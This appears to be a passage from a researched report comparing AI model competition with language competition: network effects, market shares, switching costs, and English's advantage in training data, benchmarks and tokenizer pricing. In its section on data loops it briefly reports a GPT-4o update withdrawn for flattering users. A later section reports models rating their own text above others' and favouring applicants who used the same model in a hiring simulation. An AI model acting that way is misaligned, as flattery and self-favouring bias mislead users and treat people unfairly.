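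The equation fits AI badly in at least two ways. Abrams and Strogatz assumed that nobody adopts a language with no speakers, which is reasonable for languages, but every AI model starts with no users. In January 2025 the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of a month earlier, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Many of those people may not have kept using it, but they evidently did not wait for their friends to try it first. Status also changes much faster in AI, where a rival developer can overtake the leader with a single release. A language's status usually shifts over decades, though it can change faster when an empire falls. De Swaan describes how the countries of central and eastern Europe quickly dropped Russian as their first foreign language in the 1990s.

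Stauffer and Schulze distrust equations of this kind in general, because the equations replace individuals with averages and can be wrong about which groups survive.

### Correspondents do not need the same model

Two people need a common language to talk, but not a common AI model. One can draft a letter with Claude, and the other can read it unaided or have Gemini summarise it. Any gain from being understood by more people therefore comes from the choice of language, such as English or Spanish, and not from the choice of model. For ordinary writing, translation and questions, a value of *a* near 0 seems right.

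Some products give people a reason to use the same model as their friends or colleagues. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in late 2025, which let several people talk with the model in one conversation, but everyone has to use ChatGPT. Colleagues who share files and saved instructions in one company's product also have a reason to stay with it. This pull is mostly local, since an accountant in Leeds gains nothing when a law firm in Lyon picks the same supplier. In models of language competition that include geography, local pulls can protect the weaker language. Seoane and Mira describe a simulation in which a compact community kept a language with a status of 0.45 alive and eventually drove out its rival, while the same language died when its speakers were spread more thinly. Similar clusters of users could preserve several AI models as easily as one.

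Using several models is also far easier than speaking several languages, since becoming bilingual takes years and opening a second account takes minutes. In Mira and Paredes's terms, *k* is close to 1. The dispute about bilinguals has a fairly clear answer here, because someone who pays for two models is a customer of both companies and gives both a reason to continue. Leaving a model altogether can still be hard, for example if it holds years of a person's conversations, but it would be just as hard if nobody else used the model.

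### Data, tools and formats

Users can also help one another indirectly. The more people use a product, the more its developer learns about what they want, and the developer can use that knowledge to improve the product for everyone.

There is good evidence that data from users can help improve a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI paid contractors to write and rank answers to requests that customers had sent to its models. After training on these, a model with 1.3 billion weights gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But a rival could hire contractors too. The coding tool Cursor is a closer match to the loop. Its makers reported in 2025 that they had retrained its suggestion feature on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new version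 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

More data from users does not always make a better product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people, and the company said its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely cause. Some improvements need no users. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason largely by using mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. This training brought R1 close to OpenAI's best released model, although DeepSeek had far fewer users than OpenAI.

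Web search is the strongest precedent for a data loop that protects an incumbent. In August 2024 a US court found that Google's far larger amount of search data improved its results and helped it keep its monopoly. A year later the court ordered Google to share some of that data with competitors. Search may depend on users more than chatbots do, because a search engine has to learn which pages satisfy people for millions of rare queries, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons. Formal models of writers who adapt to an AI system describe another loop, which operates through that text.

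Letting *s* rise with *x* in the equation represents a data loop better than raising *a* does, because people want the better product and do not care who else has it. If *a* stays at 0 and each extra percentage point of share adds half a point to a model's status, a challenger that would have settled at 60% on its merits settles at 70% instead, whatever share it starts with. To keep a better rival out, an extra point of share would have to add more than a point of status over at least part of the range. That seems unlikely for a large incumbent, because a developer usually learns less from the millionth rating of an answer than from the thousandth, but developers have published too little to settle the question.

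Software built around a model could have a stronger effect. In 1999 a US court found that Windows was hard to displace partly because developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs. OpenAI has tried to build something similar. By January 2024 people had made more than three million customised versions of ChatGPT, though this figure is little evidence of how many were used or whether they kept anyone from leaving.

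So far, developers have mostly adopted shared formats that let tools work with more than one model. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside data and software. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and later used it as the basis for its kit for building apps inside ChatGPT. In December 2025 the two companies helped set up a foundation to look after the protocol and other common standards. Many of OpenAI's competitors also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often send the same request to a different model by changing a few lines of code.

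A connector that someone writes for ChatGPT can therefore also benefit people who use Claude, so the network effect favors the shared format rather than one model. This resembles the finding by Gabszewicz and colleagues that people have less reason to learn a foreign language once its speakers have learned theirs. This compatibility could end if a company with a commanding lead decided it no longer needed it, as dominant software companies have done before.

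### Agents that work best with their own kind

AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, may come closest to creating the pull that a language has, because they increasingly have to deal with one another. If an agent cooperated much better with copies of itself than with other models, a business would want the model its suppliers and customers already used.

The clearest demonstration of such an effect comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other limited hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) studied agents that had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves. These agents scored close to the maximum of 25 points with their copies but only a few points, on average, with agents that had learned separately by the same method, because each had developed private conventions about what a hint meant. A training method that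 discouraged arbitrary conventions greatly improved play between separately trained agents.

Agents based on language models have less need for private conventions, since they can explain themselves in English or computer code. The evidence on whether they work better with copies of the same model is mixed. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, got better answers by having several different models build on one another's drafts. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, often did better still by combining several drafts from the single best model. They attributed this to the weaker models that mixing tends to bring in, which is a reason to use the best model regardless of who else uses it.

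Models sometimes favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu et al., 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs.

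If most employers screened applications with one model, applicants would have a reason to use it even if they preferred another. This is the closest parallel in AI to learning a language because employers speak it. But English speakers benefit when a foreigner learns English, whereas an employer gains nothing when applicants use its screening model, and may shortlist the wrong people. Employers therefore have a reason to remove the model's bias towards its own writing, and Xu and colleagues found that simple changes cut this bias by more than half.

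## How concentrated is AI use, and what does it cost to leave a model?

Even without a network effect, people may stay with one AI model because it is hard to leave. Whether this has entrenched any model depends partly on how far ahead the leader is, and estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 range from under half to about four-fifths.

### What the figures count

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts visits to the websites of seven assistants, as estimated by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. It leaves out phone apps, assistants inside other products (such as Meta AI), and the main Chinese assistants other than DeepSeek.

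Sensor Tower (2026), another data company, counts the people who use each assistant on the web or in an app. ChatGPT's share by this measure fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that at the end of May ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million. The percentage shares match each assistant's users divided by the sum for all assistants, so a person who uses two assistants probably counts twice. Most chatbot users may therefore still use ChatGPT, even though its share is 46.4%.

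ChatGPT's share is much larger when app sessions are counted along with web visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that includes both. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September 2026, but its website drew about 6 billion visits that month, so roughly nine in ten sessions took place in the app. Someone who opens the app ten times a day adds ten sessions to the total.

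For businesses, the best regular figures come from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, gives the share of Ramp's customers that pay each developer. As The Decoder points out, this share doesn't measure how much they spend or use, and Ramp's customers are mostly American. The figures also miss many businesses that get Gemini as part of a Google office subscription.

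Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, mostly through the website Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that a download is any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers counts as one download. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Hugging Face's totals for 2026. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, cites more than 3 billion downloads, but that figure covers all years and includes other websites.

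| Measure | Period | Leader | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits to seven assistants | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% |
| Users on the web and in apps | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46.4% | Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
| Web and app sessions of six assistants | September 2026 | ChatGPT, about 81% | No rival reached 10% |
| Businesses on Ramp paying each developer | October 2026 | Anthropic, 44.8% | OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
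| Hugging Face downloads | 2026, as of August | Qwen, 2.045 billion | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million |

None of these figures is the share of a single model. ChatGPT is a product that runs on several models, and Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's Copilot runs partly on OpenAI's models, so those models reach more people than ChatGPT does. Businesses on Ramp mostly buy from two developers, but the 69.5% of their October spending that went to the most advanced models was split among four model lines: Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra.

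The leader also varies somewhat by country. ChatGPT had 62.9% of web visits in the United States in October. In September it led in 16 of the 18 other countries that Momentic lists, with shares ranging from 43.6% in Russia to 68.2% in the United Kingdom. Gemini narrowly led in Italy and came close in Vietnam and Turkey. DeepSeek led in China with 73.2% of visits to the seven assistants, but Chinese assistants outside the seven, such as Doubao, are larger there.

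### How the leaders have changed

In mid-2023, fewer than 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, VentureBeat reports. By October 2025, 14.3% paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, by which time OpenAI had slipped to 32.3%. OpenAI has since recovered, and both companies now have more business customers than ever.

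Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses buying AI for the first time. *The Great AI Switching*, by jingwho, uses Ramp's data to track which suppliers these businesses chose between March 2024 and February 2026. The share choosing OpenAI fell from 82% to 32%, while the share choosing Anthropic rose from 13% to 65%. These businesses had no earlier supplier to leave, so their choices are weak evidence about the cost of leaving one.

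The same caution applies to consumers. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, before recovering to 56.6% in October. But ChatGPT received only 2% fewer visits that October than a year earlier. Total visits to the seven assistants rose by 27% over that year, and nearly all of the growth went to Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT therefore lost share mostly because visits to its rivals grew, though new visitors may have replaced some who left. Its lead did not attract newcomers as a strong network effect would have, but existing users may still have found it hard to leave.

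The leader has changed most clearly among open-weight models. Lambert and Brand describe three phases since ChatGPT's release, led first by the French company Mistral, then by Meta's Llama and now by Qwen. They find that Meta's share of new derivatives (models that other people make by adapting a published one) peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's had risen to 69%. They count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

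Despite this turnover, the concentration of downloads among models, developers and countries began to rise again in 2025 after falling considerably, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen accounted for about half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used only one family of models.

The best-performing model changes more often than the most-used one. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google first took the lead that August, and xAI in February 2025. The pace has since quickened. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026. Three weeks later, it ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and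 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

ChatGPT's monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. If people always used the top-ranked model, its traffic would have risen and fallen with these rankings.

### When users had a reason to leave

OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department in February 2026 set off a boycott campaign called QuitGPT. The blog Smart Toolbox AI (2026) reports a 295% jump in uninstalls of ChatGPT and 1.5 million pledges to quit. An American Bazaar article on Sensor Tower's data also describes a surge in uninstalls. A 295% jump means uninstalls almost quadrupled, but without knowing the usual number of uninstalls, we can't tell how many people left. If everyone who signed a pledge had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.14% of its monthly users.

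Claude's visits more than doubled between February and March, from 290 million to 614 million. The gain lasted, and monthly visits never fell below 947 million from May onwards. The counts don't track individuals, so they can't show how many people later reinstalled ChatGPT or kept using it alongside Claude.

DeepSeek's gain was briefer. Its share of web visits fell from 12.1% in February 2025, just after it became famous, to 6.3% by May and 4.2% by October. ChatGPT's share rose slightly between February and May. Many people apparently tried DeepSeek and then went back to what they had used before.

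A government ban can force users to leave a model. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians increased their use of tools to bypass the block (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, 2023). Gemini's current lead in Italy probably has little to do with that month, since Gemini is almost as strong in Turkey and Vietnam.

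Longer restrictions seem to matter more. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and DeepSeek has 32.1% of visits in Russia, compared with under 3% in every other country on Momentic's list except China. But ChatGPT still has 43.6% of visits in Russia and 17.7% in China, so many people there evidently make an effort to use it despite the restrictions.

Outages test how readily people can turn to a substitute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, 2024) found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages. If every investor who relied on ChatGPT had immediately opened another assistant, trading should not have changed. But an outage lasting a few hours gives people little reason to set up an alternative, and the alternatives were weaker then.

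Price changes have moved tasks between models more visibly than they have moved customers between developers. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid for a given amount of text fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were sensitive to price, but that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Businesses send simple tasks to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for hard tasks. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* cites UBS analysts who describe this as a main way of cutting costs. A business that does this keeps its account with the expensive developer but buys less from it.

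### What a user would lose

Stored memory makes it harder to switch assistants, because one that has a record of someone's job, family and past projects needs less explanation than a new one. ChatGPT lets users export their conversations as a file, and European law gives people a right to receive the data they have supplied in a machine-readable form. That right does not clearly cover what a company has inferred from the data. Since October 2025, Claude has let users import memories copied from ChatGPT or Gemini. Users can transfer a page of facts about themselves this way in minutes, but years of conversations are harder to transfer usefully because the new assistant may not pick out what still matters.

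Personal agents could make leaving harder because they act for the user as well as remember things. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts that a user connects. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to Mark Zuckerberg. A user can reconnect an email account to a rival agent in a few clicks, but would lose standing instructions, half-finished errands and the trust built by watching an agent spend money sensibly for months. These products are too new for anyone to know how many people leave them.

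Businesses have to connect models to their own software, but the cost of changing models looks low so far. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes changing models as far less trouble than replacing the systems that hold customer or staff records. Kharazian's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of moving between coding models as "minimal". Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another AI supplier. Some of them probably added Anthropic without dropping the other supplier, since 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI in the spring paid both.

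In Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, there are two explanations for paying both. Different teams may prefer different models, or businesses may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If they were about to settle, the overlap should shrink. It has grown instead:

- In that earlier report, 16% of all businesses on Ramp paid both companies, up from 8% a year before.
- The figures for April 2026 imply about 23%. Anthropic's 34.4% and OpenAI's 32.3% add up to 66.7%, and if 52% of their combined customers pay both, the overlap is 66.7 × 0.52/1.52.
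- In October the overlap was at least 28.6%. The two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI at all.

A business that already pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract. This matters more because 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that the two companies get from Ramp's customers. Those businesses are mostly similar firms in technology, finance and technical services, so if a change leads one of them to move, others might well do the same.

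Instructions tuned to one model also make it harder to leave. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that trivial layout changes could greatly change a model's accuracy, and that a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to layout, but a company with hundreds of tested instructions would still have to retest them if it switched. Staying wouldn't avoid this work altogether, because the company would have to do much the same when its current supplier replaced a model.

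Habit is harder to measure than any of these, because frequent use of ChatGPT could mean that people are used to it or that they like it. ChatGPT's web visitors came back 12 times on average in September 2026, compared with about 8 times for Gemini's and Claude's. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts use at about 215 minutes a month per person for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to data from the research firm Apptopia, only one in five AI users has more than one app. Consumers seem less inclined than businesses to keep a second assistant, even though free versions are available.

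### Where switching costs almost nothing

OpenRouter lets customers use many developers' models through one account, so its figures give some idea of what happens to market shares when switching costs are near zero.

Lambert and Brand tracked how much text different open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. Meta had a 37.4% share in January 2025, but a year later none of its models was among the month's ten most used. DeepSeek then had 31.1% and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Over 14 months, Chinese models' share of this open-weight use rose from 2.8% to more than 70%.

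Meta kept its share better among people who adapt models, and still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives after a year of few releases. This may be partly because these people would have to rebuild more tools and experience if they switched. Qwen led downloads by a wide margin but was not among the leaders on OpenRouter. Its downloads come mostly from small models that people run on their own machines, whereas OpenRouter's customers pay others to run large ones.

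OpenRouter's customers are unusual, since people who want to stay with one supplier have little reason to sign up. The decline of Meta's models there is therefore a poor guide to what an accountant with a ChatGPT subscription will do. But it does show that a share of more than a third can disappear within a year when switching is easy.

### Defaults that users leave alone

Most people use whatever model a product offers first. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users generally had to select OpenAI's slower "reasoning" models themselves. GPT-5 then introduced a system that sent harder questions to a reasoning model automatically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some of the people who still didn't use one may not have needed it that day, but the increase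 shows how much use had depended on whether people had to select the model themselves. Figures on how many people change an assistant's tone or memory settings are harder to find.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that helps separate inattention from preference. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only about one percentage point. But when they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. A third of the people they paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Most users preferred Google when asked, but some preferred it partly because they had never given Bing a fair trial. Something similar may be true of ChatGPT, which many people heard of before any other chatbot.

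Preinstallation alone does not make an assistant popular. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, its browser and its office software. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in a February survey that 17% of American adults used it at all, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. Among people aged 65 and over, Copilot (10%) was almost level with Gemini (11%). *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic by the OECD's AI team, suggests that built-in links and employer-paid subscriptions may explain Copilot's older audience. Copilot's American web visits roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but about two-thirds ended after a single page. Momentic suspects that another Microsoft product was sending people there.

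Google has a stronger position because people already use its search engine. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that AI-written summaries appear on nearly four in ten American searches, and that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Searchers who see these summaries read the output of Google's models without choosing an assistant, and the shares in the table don't include this use.

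A default of this kind protects the company that controls the product, which may not be the model's developer. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base a new version of its assistant Siri on Google's Gemini models. Someone who uses Siri out of habit may be loyal to the iPhone but not to Gemini, and Apple could later change the supplier without asking them. Microsoft could likewise move more of Copilot from OpenAI's models to its own.

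### Dominant, but how entrenched?

ChatGPT is dominant among consumers by most of these measures, although Sensor Tower's figure of 46.4% is less than half. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is dominant among businesses, and neither looks entrenched, because so many customers pay both. Qwen has dominated downloads of open-weight models only since 2025, and Llama lost a similar position quickly.

ChatGPT kept its traffic in months when testers ranked other developers' models above OpenAI's, which is compatible with either mild entrenchment or satisfied customers. The switching cost *c* may exceed the gain *g* from a better model only because *g* is small. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email may gain almost nothing from a model that scores higher on hard science questions. If *g* is close to zero, even a trivial *c* would keep them, and they would lose little by staying. A clearer test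 would need a rival that was noticeably better at everyday tasks.

The evidence against lock-in is much stronger than the evidence for it. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by more than 20 percentage points in little over a year without any ban or breakup, and Anthropic went from almost no business customers to the lead in under three years. But most of these figures describe chatbots and coding tools. If personal agents manage people's email, shopping and appointments, the switching cost *c* could rise well above anything ChatGPT's users have faced.

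## Does AI strengthen or weaken the dominance of English?

A person who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Qwen may find that the new model also works best in English. AI could therefore entrench English even if no company keeps its lead. Researchers could use Phillipson's theory to look for three effects: more resources for English, an unfair burden on people who use other languages, and the displacement of those languages. Machine translation tends to weaken the dominance of English, since it lets people deal with foreigners without learning the language.

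### More English than the web contains

English made up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and roughly 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, according to figures that Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collect in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* Those models came out between 2020 and 2023, and developers now rarely publish such figures for their leading models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the shares for widely used open-weight models indirectly, by having each model generate random text and counting how often each language appears, assuming that the output mirrors the training data. By this measure, the models' training data had a far higher share of English than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from.

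*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that English accounted for only 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl in July 2026. Much of the English above that share in models' training data must therefore come from developers' decisions about what to add and filter out.

Even training data designed to be multilingual can be mostly English. *MrBERT* (2026) breaks down the 6.1 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) used to train a model on 35 European languages, computer code and mathematics. English makes up 67% of them, Spanish 9% and Irish 0.01%, so the model was trained on about 6,500 times as much English as Irish.

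Some developers now use translation to make up for missing text in other languages, which can spread English content further. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection made by translating about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from these translations, but the subjects and examples are those of English-language websites. NVIDIA, the American chip company, translated text from other languages into English to get more good English data, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

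It is less clear whether English's share of the web is falling. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English falling from 63.6% of websites in January 2022 to 49.6% in February 2026. But the same series shows German falling from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then returning to 6.0%. Such a large swing is hard to believe, so a change in the sample or the method probably explains part of the fall in English too. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* also argues that W3Techs wrongly counts some sites as English because they have English buttons or show an error message in English.

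On resources, then, the parallel with Phillipson holds whichever company leads, because competing developers draw on much the same web.

### Accuracy in other languages

On standard tests, the strongest models now do almost as well in many smaller languages as in English. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, had professional translators put existing tests into Southeast Asian languages for *DeepSEA*, which covers 12 languages. Four have plenty of digital text (Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino), and eight have less, including Lao, Khmer and Javanese. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems each model solved.

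| Model | English | Four better-resourced languages | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

The small open-weight models at the bottom date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A school or clinic could run these small models on its own computers, but a Lao speaker who depends on them faces a much wider gap than one who subscribes to Gemini.

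The gap between English and other languages reappears on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested seven AI agents on errands in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, first in English and then in ten other languages. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 18.4 points (a small Qwen model). Larger models from the same family didn't have smaller gaps.

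Part of this gap comes from the test. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of it to failures by the agents, 35% to faults in the machine translation of the tasks and 10% to errors in grading. If those proportions held for every agent, the agents' own failures would account for about 5 to 10 points. Outside English, the agents also looked things up more often and took fewer actions. Some of the most serious mistakes came in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, where the lack of articles and plural endings can leave it unclear whether an instruction covers one item or several.

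*XLGoBench* (2026) helps explain why the gap between languages is small in school mathematics and large for agents. On its simplest puzzles, models scored near 100% in every language. Differences appeared only as the puzzles became more complex, and were largest for Tamil and Telugu. A test on which models score near 100% in thirty languages may therefore be too easy to reveal differences that still affect people's work. However, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one of the tasks and about equally well in both on the rest.

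### Paying by the token

Companies that build software on a model usually pay by the token. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that its makers derive from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in Odia or Amharic break into many pieces. The same message in those languages then costs more, takes longer to process and uses up more of the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

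Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured this in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* by comparing about 2,000 English sentences with professional translations into Indian languages. With the tokenizer OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali, in its own script, 13.7 times. They also calculated the cost of a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month at November 2026 prices. The table gives some of these costs in thousands of rupees.

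| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek's cheaper model | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.6 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Hindi | 89.1 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 4.7 |
| Bengali | 97.3 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Odia | 283.6 | 47.3 | 37.9 | 5.1 |

English is the cheapest language in each column, but costs differ more between columns. Running the chatbot in Odia on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, costs less than a tenth as much as running it in English on GPT-4o. These costs don't reflect answer quality, and they were calculated as if customer-service conversations split into tokens the same way as the test sentences. Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has built a competing tokenizer, although they left it out of this comparison.

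Measurements of the premium can differ widely even for the same language and tokenizer. For Yoruba with the GPT-4o tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives 1.85 times English, while *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) gives 3.14. Câmara, who founded a company that sells an alternative, used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a short legal text. He also puts Vietnamese at 3.56 times English, although Han and colleagues found it close to English. His text may store accented letters in separate pieces, which would inflate the count. His figure of 6.8 for Amharic is less surprising because Amharic has its own script.

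The tokenization premium has fallen fast for the larger languages. Between the tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it dropped from 7.67 to 1.79 for Gujarati and from 8.94 to 1.95 for Malayalam, though it rose slightly for Santali. Open-weight models have sometimes lagged. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

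This burden is unfair, but it only partly fits Phillipson's sense of exploitation. An Odia-speaking business pays more, but English speakers receive none of the money, and some of it covers the extra computing. People who pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot may notice the premium only when they reach a usage limit sooner.

### English inside the model

Researchers have looked inside models for signs that they process other languages through English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers worked out which word each layer would have produced if it had been the last. Neither the question nor the answer contained English, but in the middle layers the English word was often more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese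 word became more likely near the final layer.

Wendler and colleagues thought that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. If so, the model need not be translating into English and back. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely the same internal components to represent smallness and oppositeness, though English still had some advantage as the default language of the answer. Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a lot of Japanese used both Japanese and English in their middle layers, so the role of English seems to depend on the training data.

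Models also tend to reason better when they write out their reasoning in English. Han and colleagues gave models the same problems with instructions to reason step by step either in English or in the language of the problem. Reasoning in English worked at least as well throughout, and its advantage was greater in science and in languages with less text. In mathematics, the choice of language made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models were told to reason in English, the instructions were also in English, so some models may have done better because they understood the instructions better.

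The pattern was similar for summaries. SEA-LION, a Singaporean model, wrote better summaries of English articles when it first summarised them in English and then translated the result. The gain was 4.4 points in the eight languages with less text and 1.0 in the other four.

Languages other than English can also cause interference. In Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in Cebuano, which has more speakers, it means "body". Han and colleagues saw models answer Ilocano problems about weeks as if they were about health.

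Language models mostly write American English. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings or words for the same thing, and counted how often each form appeared in training data. American forms were more common in all six pretraining datasets they checked and in all 21 post-training datasets, where they made up 76% of the matches. Models asked for English, with no variety specified, mostly produced American English. Asking for British English made American forms less common but did not always eliminate them. The United States has far more people than Britain, which explains some of this, but schools in India, Nigeria and many other countries have traditionally taught British forms.

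### Does colonial history explain the gaps?

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply Phillipson's theory to AI. They compare two scores for each of 7,613 languages. "Vitality" combines the number of native speakers with a rating of how securely parents pass the language on. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language materials, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows whether a language is more or less visible online than its offline strength suggests.

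They sort the languages into four groups:

- "Strongholds" (33%) score high on both.
- "Digital Echoes" (6%) are weak offline but well represented online, often because of religious use or past prestige.
- "Fading Voices" (36%) score low on both.
- "Invisible Giants" (27%) are strong offline but nearly absent online.

The last group is their main concern. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little digital text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more text than that number would suggest.

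The group sizes are less reliable than they seem. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median of each score. That would put half of all languages high on each measure and make the number of Digital Echoes equal the number of Invisible Giants. But their published shares put about 60% of languages high on vitality and 39% high on digitality. Their charts appear to divide the languages at the average, which is reasonable but makes the ratio of 27% to 6% depend on how skewed the scores are. The name "Giants" is also misleading for most of the group's roughly 2,000 languages, because only about 400 languages in the world have a million or more native speakers.

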